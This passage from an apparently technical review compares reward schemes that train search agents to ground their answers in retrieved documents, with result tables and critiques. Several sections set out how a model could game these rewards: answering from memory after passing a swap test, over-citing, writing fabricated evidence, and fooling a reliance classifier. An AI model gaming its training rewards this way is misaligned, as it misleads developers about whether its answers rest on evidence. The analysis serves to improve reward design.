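Here c̄ is a running average of correctness over recent batches, τ is a threshold, κ sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is the logistic function. While the model gets few answers right, c̄ is below τ, so α is above 0.5 and support counts for more. As accuracy improves, the weight shifts to correctness. Ma and colleagues do this because correctness alone gives an untrained agent too little to learn from.

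The total is the average of the citation, swap and answer parts, or −1 if the basic format is invalid. The table applies this rule to invented rollouts of the Citibank question. It assumes that a verdict that responds to the swap scores 0.7, a rollout without a search scores 0 for the swap, and α is 0.8 early in training and 0.2 later.

| Rollout | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents and answers "James Madison" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
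| Judges the documents well, then answers "James Madison" from memory | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Says "yes" to any documents, then answers "James Madison" from memory | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trusts a document with the wrong year and answers "Thomas Jefferson" | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Answers "James Madison" without searching | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The reward distinguishes a model that answers "yes" to anything from one that responds to the content. It also strongly encourages searching, including when the model could answer correctly without it. Even with α at 0, a correct answer without a search would earn 0.33, less than the 0.57 for the well-cited wrong answer.

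### The results and the missing comparison

Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples from GPT-5, keeping only examples with valid citations and between 3 and 10 steps. They then trained it with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using groups of eight rollouts. They tested it on 512 questions from each of six datasets and on the 125 questions in Bamboogle.

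| Question set | DeepResearcher+, judge | Proof-of-Use, judge | DeepResearcher+, F1 | Proof-of-Use, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67.4 | 78.0 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Average of all seven | 60.2 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 57.2 |

The Proof-of-Use model beat DeepResearcher+ on every dataset by both measures. But the base version of Search-R1 had a higher F1 than Proof-of-Use on HotpotQA (55.9), and the original DeepResearcher had a higher F1 on TriviaQA and Bamboogle, so the claim that Proof-of-Use consistently beats all earlier systems is too strong.

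The average gain is 7.2 points by the judge's scores and 4.6 by F1. Proof-of-Use trains on a judge's ratings of correctness, and GPT-4o-mini, the only judge the paper names, apparently scores the test answers too. Part of the 7.2-point gain may therefore come from learning to phrase answers in a way this judge accepts. The F1 gain suggests that the improvement isn't only in phrasing.

The improvement is harder to credit to the new rewards, because the Proof-of-Use model first learned from GPT-5's worked examples, while the researchers trained DeepResearcher+ from scratch. Imitation alone doesn't explain the result, since the model that had learned only from the examples reached just 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA by the judge's scoring. But the experiments don't include a model that starts from the same examples and then trains on ordinary format and answer rewards, so they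 don't show how much the citation, swap and support scores add.

In the ablations, testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training more stable and raised the final performance. With a fixed mixture of support and correctness, the model learned more slowly and its performance levelled off lower. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed late in the run. Ma and colleagues also plot a run without the swap test, the part aimed most directly at tool-call hacking, but they don't discuss the result.

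The researchers tested the agents with unfamiliar tools on two biomedical question sets. When they added a tool irrelevant to the task, DeepResearcher's score on BioASQ fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use model's fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. This is good evidence that Proof-of-Use makes tool choice more robust, but it doesn't show whether either model's answers depended on the documents.

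### What the swap test can miss

A model can give valid citations without using the documents it cites. The citation reward requires only that the IDs exist, so a model could cite the first document every time. The swap test is meant to catch this, but it checks only the model's "yes" or "no" verdict on whether the text is relevant. A model can learn to give the right verdict and then answer from memory. In the table above, that rollout gets the same reward as one that bases its answer on the documents.

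The reason for measuring the new probability of "yes" instead of testing the answer is probably that it takes less computation. The software can store its computation up to the changed documents, so it needs only one short extra pass. To test the answer, the model would have to write the rest of the rollout again, possibly with new searches.

The replacement texts also make the test easier than it sounds. After a "yes", the new text is about an unrelated topic, so spotting the word "Citibank" may be enough to tell the two apart. A passage about Citibank with the wrong founding year would be a harder test and would better show whether the model reads the details. After a "no", the planted passage need not be true, so the reward favours a model that becomes more confident when it sees plausible text. This is a problem because the web contains many plausible errors.

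The model also has an incentive to cite too many documents. Suppose two of five documents give the founding year and the model cites one of them. After the swap, the other still gives the year, so a careful model should still answer "yes", and it gets almost no reward. If it had cited all five, the swap would have removed both copies of the year, and the probability of "yes" would have dropped sharply. Neither the citation reward nor the support score penalizes surplus documents.

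A judge model can be wrong about whether the cited text supports an answer. It may pass an answer just because the text mentions the right name. Even a correct judgement of support doesn't show that the model being trained took its answer from that text. If the documents contain "James Madison" and the model could have produced the name without searching, the support score is 1 whether or not it used the documents.

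### A bonus for finding the right passage

Jin and colleagues tested a much simpler retrieval reward. It adds 0.1 to their four-case reward when the answer is wrong, the format is right and the reference answer appears in the retrieved passages. It is meant to encourage good queries before the model can turn the results into good answers. The table gives average exact match over seven question sets for base models all trained with the format reward.

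| Model | Algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B | PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The 3B model with PPO did worse on all seven sets, but a single unlucky run could cause that, and the 4.9-point drop is within the range that Jayadas and colleagues saw between seeds. The other three changes are small. Jin and colleagues also tried different bonus sizes for the 7B model with PPO and found that larger ones lowered the final performance. The bonus at least didn't help, and they conclude that the answer reward already teaches the model to write good queries.

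The bonus also goes only to rollouts where the retrieved text contained the answer and the model still got it wrong. The queries in these rollouts deserve credit, but the update also reinforces the misreading of the evidence. Under GRPO, when every rollout in the group is well-formed but wrong, normalisation again makes a small bonus count as much as a large one.

A search can also easily pass a string-match check by accident. Some HotpotQA questions ask which of two magazines fits a description. A search for either name will probably return text containing the reference answer at least half the time, whether or not that text settles the question. When the reference answer is "yes" or "no", almost any long passage may contain it. More searches return more text, which makes an accidental match more likely.

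### A second model that sees only the evidence

*R-Search* tests evidence by giving it to someone else. After its last search, the policy writes an evidence block with the facts it considers relevant, and then its answer. A second model, whose parameters stay fixed, receives the question and the evidence block but not the documents, and writes its own answer. The reward is

R = F1 of the policy's answer + F1 of the second model's answer + format

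where the format part is worth up to 0.4, half for the answer block and half for the evidence block. If the evidence omits the founding year of Citibank, the second model has to rely on its own memory, so it is less likely to answer "James Madison" and the policy loses reward. The second model is small, with 3 billion parameters, so that it can't easily make up for poor evidence.

The ablation used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The scores are F1.

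| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence block with its rewards | 64.4 | 77.7 | 41.6 | 58.6 |
| Evidence block without its rewards | 53.7 | 76.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |
| No evidence block | 61.9 | 77.5 | 39.6 | 57.2 |

The evidence rewards that *R-Search* describes as critical add 4.8 points when the model has to write an evidence block, but most of that gain makes up for a loss that the block itself seems to cause. The full method scores only 1.4 points higher than a version that leaves out evidence altogether. The row without evidence rewards also drops the format reward for the evidence block, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the second model's score.

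The preprint *R-Search* (2025) uses a Llama model as the checker because a model from another family is expected not to share the Qwen policy's biases. The later experiments don't support this expectation, since a Llama checker and a Qwen checker of the same size both led to an average F1 of 58.6.

A model can exploit this reward by writing the evidence from memory, in effect fabricating a document again, but in a place where the format permits it. The second model isn't given the documents, so "Citibank was founded in 1812, when James Madison was president" works equally well whether the first model took it from the search results or invented it. The evidence block could even contain only the answer.

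The prompt tells the model to preserve the documents' original wording, but no reward checks this. In the worked example in *R-Search*, the model rewrites a passage about Bank of America's plan to buy FleetBoston as a statement that it bought the company in 2004. This harmless paraphrase would fail a strict word-for-word check. A looser check for word overlap with the retrieved text would catch some invented text, but it couldn't show that the model took its answer from the evidence.

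Evidence from the trained 7B model is useful to other models. Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of 69.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA with this evidence and 31.2 with ordinary retrieval. This result doesn't settle whether the evidence came from the documents, because evidence that simply contained the right answer would also produce a large gain.

### Testing whether the answer changes

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a test closer to the definition of tool-call hacking, because it checks whether the answer depends on the retrieved documents. They cut off a rollout just before its answer, delete the retrieved documents and let the model answer again. If the answer changes, they count the original answer as relying on the evidence. They also ask the model each question without search to find out whether it needed to search.

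Running the deletion test on every searching rollout could double the number of texts the model has to generate. Search-G1 therefore runs both tests on only 300 questions at a time and trains two small classifiers to predict the results. The classifiers read the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. During training, they give every rollout two scores between 0 and 1: d, for how much the answer relies on the documents, and b, for how likely the model is to know the answer without searching. The reward is

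- 1 + 0.6 · d · (1 − b) for a right answer after a search, minus 0.02 if there was more than one search
- 1 + 0.5 · b for a right answer without a search
- 0.05 for a wrong answer
- −0.1 for an invalid rollout

Suppose the model is unlikely to know the answer to the Citibank question, with b at 0.1. A right answer after two searches earns 1.47 if d is 0.9 and 1.03 if d is 0.1. A right answer without a search earns 1.05, slightly more than one that ignores its searches. If the model probably knows the answer, answering directly earns more. With one search and full reliance, searching and answering directly earn the same when b is about 0.55. A wrong answer always earns less than a right one, however well the model used its documents, which is not guaranteed under Proof-of-Use.

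The deletion test leaves the model's reasoning in place. If that reasoning already contains "so it was Madison", the model can repeat the name without the documents, and the test won't detect that the model relied on them. Cheng and colleagues checked this by deleting the reasoning as well. The two versions of the test agreed on about 95% of rollouts, so the problem seems small on these questions.

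The study trained Qwen2.5 instruct models four times with different seeds and compared them with models trained under other reward schemes. The table shows the 3B results. The "unmoved" column covers right answers that followed a search, and shows how often the model still gave its original answer after the key fact in the documents was replaced with a false one. For the last column, human annotators judged 180 right answers per method and counted those without support in the retrieved text.

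| Training reward | Exact match, Natural Questions | Searches per question | Unmoved | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.250 | 2.2 | 6.9% | 21.1% |
| Search-R1 | 0.352 | 3.3 | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 as judge of support | 0.402 | 3.2 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Search-G1 | 0.453 | 2.1 | 3.4% | 5.0% |

Search-G1 does best in every column, and its advantage over Search-R1 on the first three measures is consistent across seeds. Its advantage over training with GPT-5 as the judge is less clear. On 600 shared questions, annotators rated nearly the same share of the two models' answers as right and grounded, 0.360 and 0.355, counting partly supported answers as half. Search-G1 also avoids the expense of a judge during training.

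With Search-R1's answer reward, 4.9% of the trained model's right answers were unmoved, compared with 6.9% of the untrained model's. This is evidence against the idea that answer rewards generally teach models to ignore their documents, at least for one search tool and short questions. The test isn't clean, though, because Cheng and colleagues changed Search-R1's reward to include a bonus of 0.5 for right answers given without a search. The bonus encourages the model to skip the search when it can answer correctly without one, which removes some of the rollouts most likely to be unmoved.

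The human judgements are less reassuring, because about one in six of the right answers Search-R1 gave after a search had no support in the documents. Changing the documents can change an answer even if the originals didn't support it. The model may copy a name from a passage without checking that the passage answers the question, or the edit may confuse the model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a changed answer doesn't prove that the original was grounded in the documents, and that deleting documents creates an unusual prompt, which might itself alter the answer.

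A model could exploit Search-G1's reward by giving fragile answers, because an answer that changes whenever the prompt looks odd gets the same credit as one that rests on evidence. GRPO adds to the risk. If all five rollouts are right and all searched once, their rewards differ only in d, so after normalisation even small errors in the classifier can steer the update.

The classifiers become less accurate as the policy changes. Cheng and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After 150 updates, the reliance classifier for the 3B model had an AUC of 0.589 on 2WikiMultiHopQA if left unchanged and 0.878 if regularly retrained, so they retrain both classifiers about every 25 updates. The decline could be ordinary drift in the hidden states, or the policy could be learning states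 that earn a high d without relying on the documents. Running the real deletion test on fresh rollouts with high scores would help distinguish these explanations.
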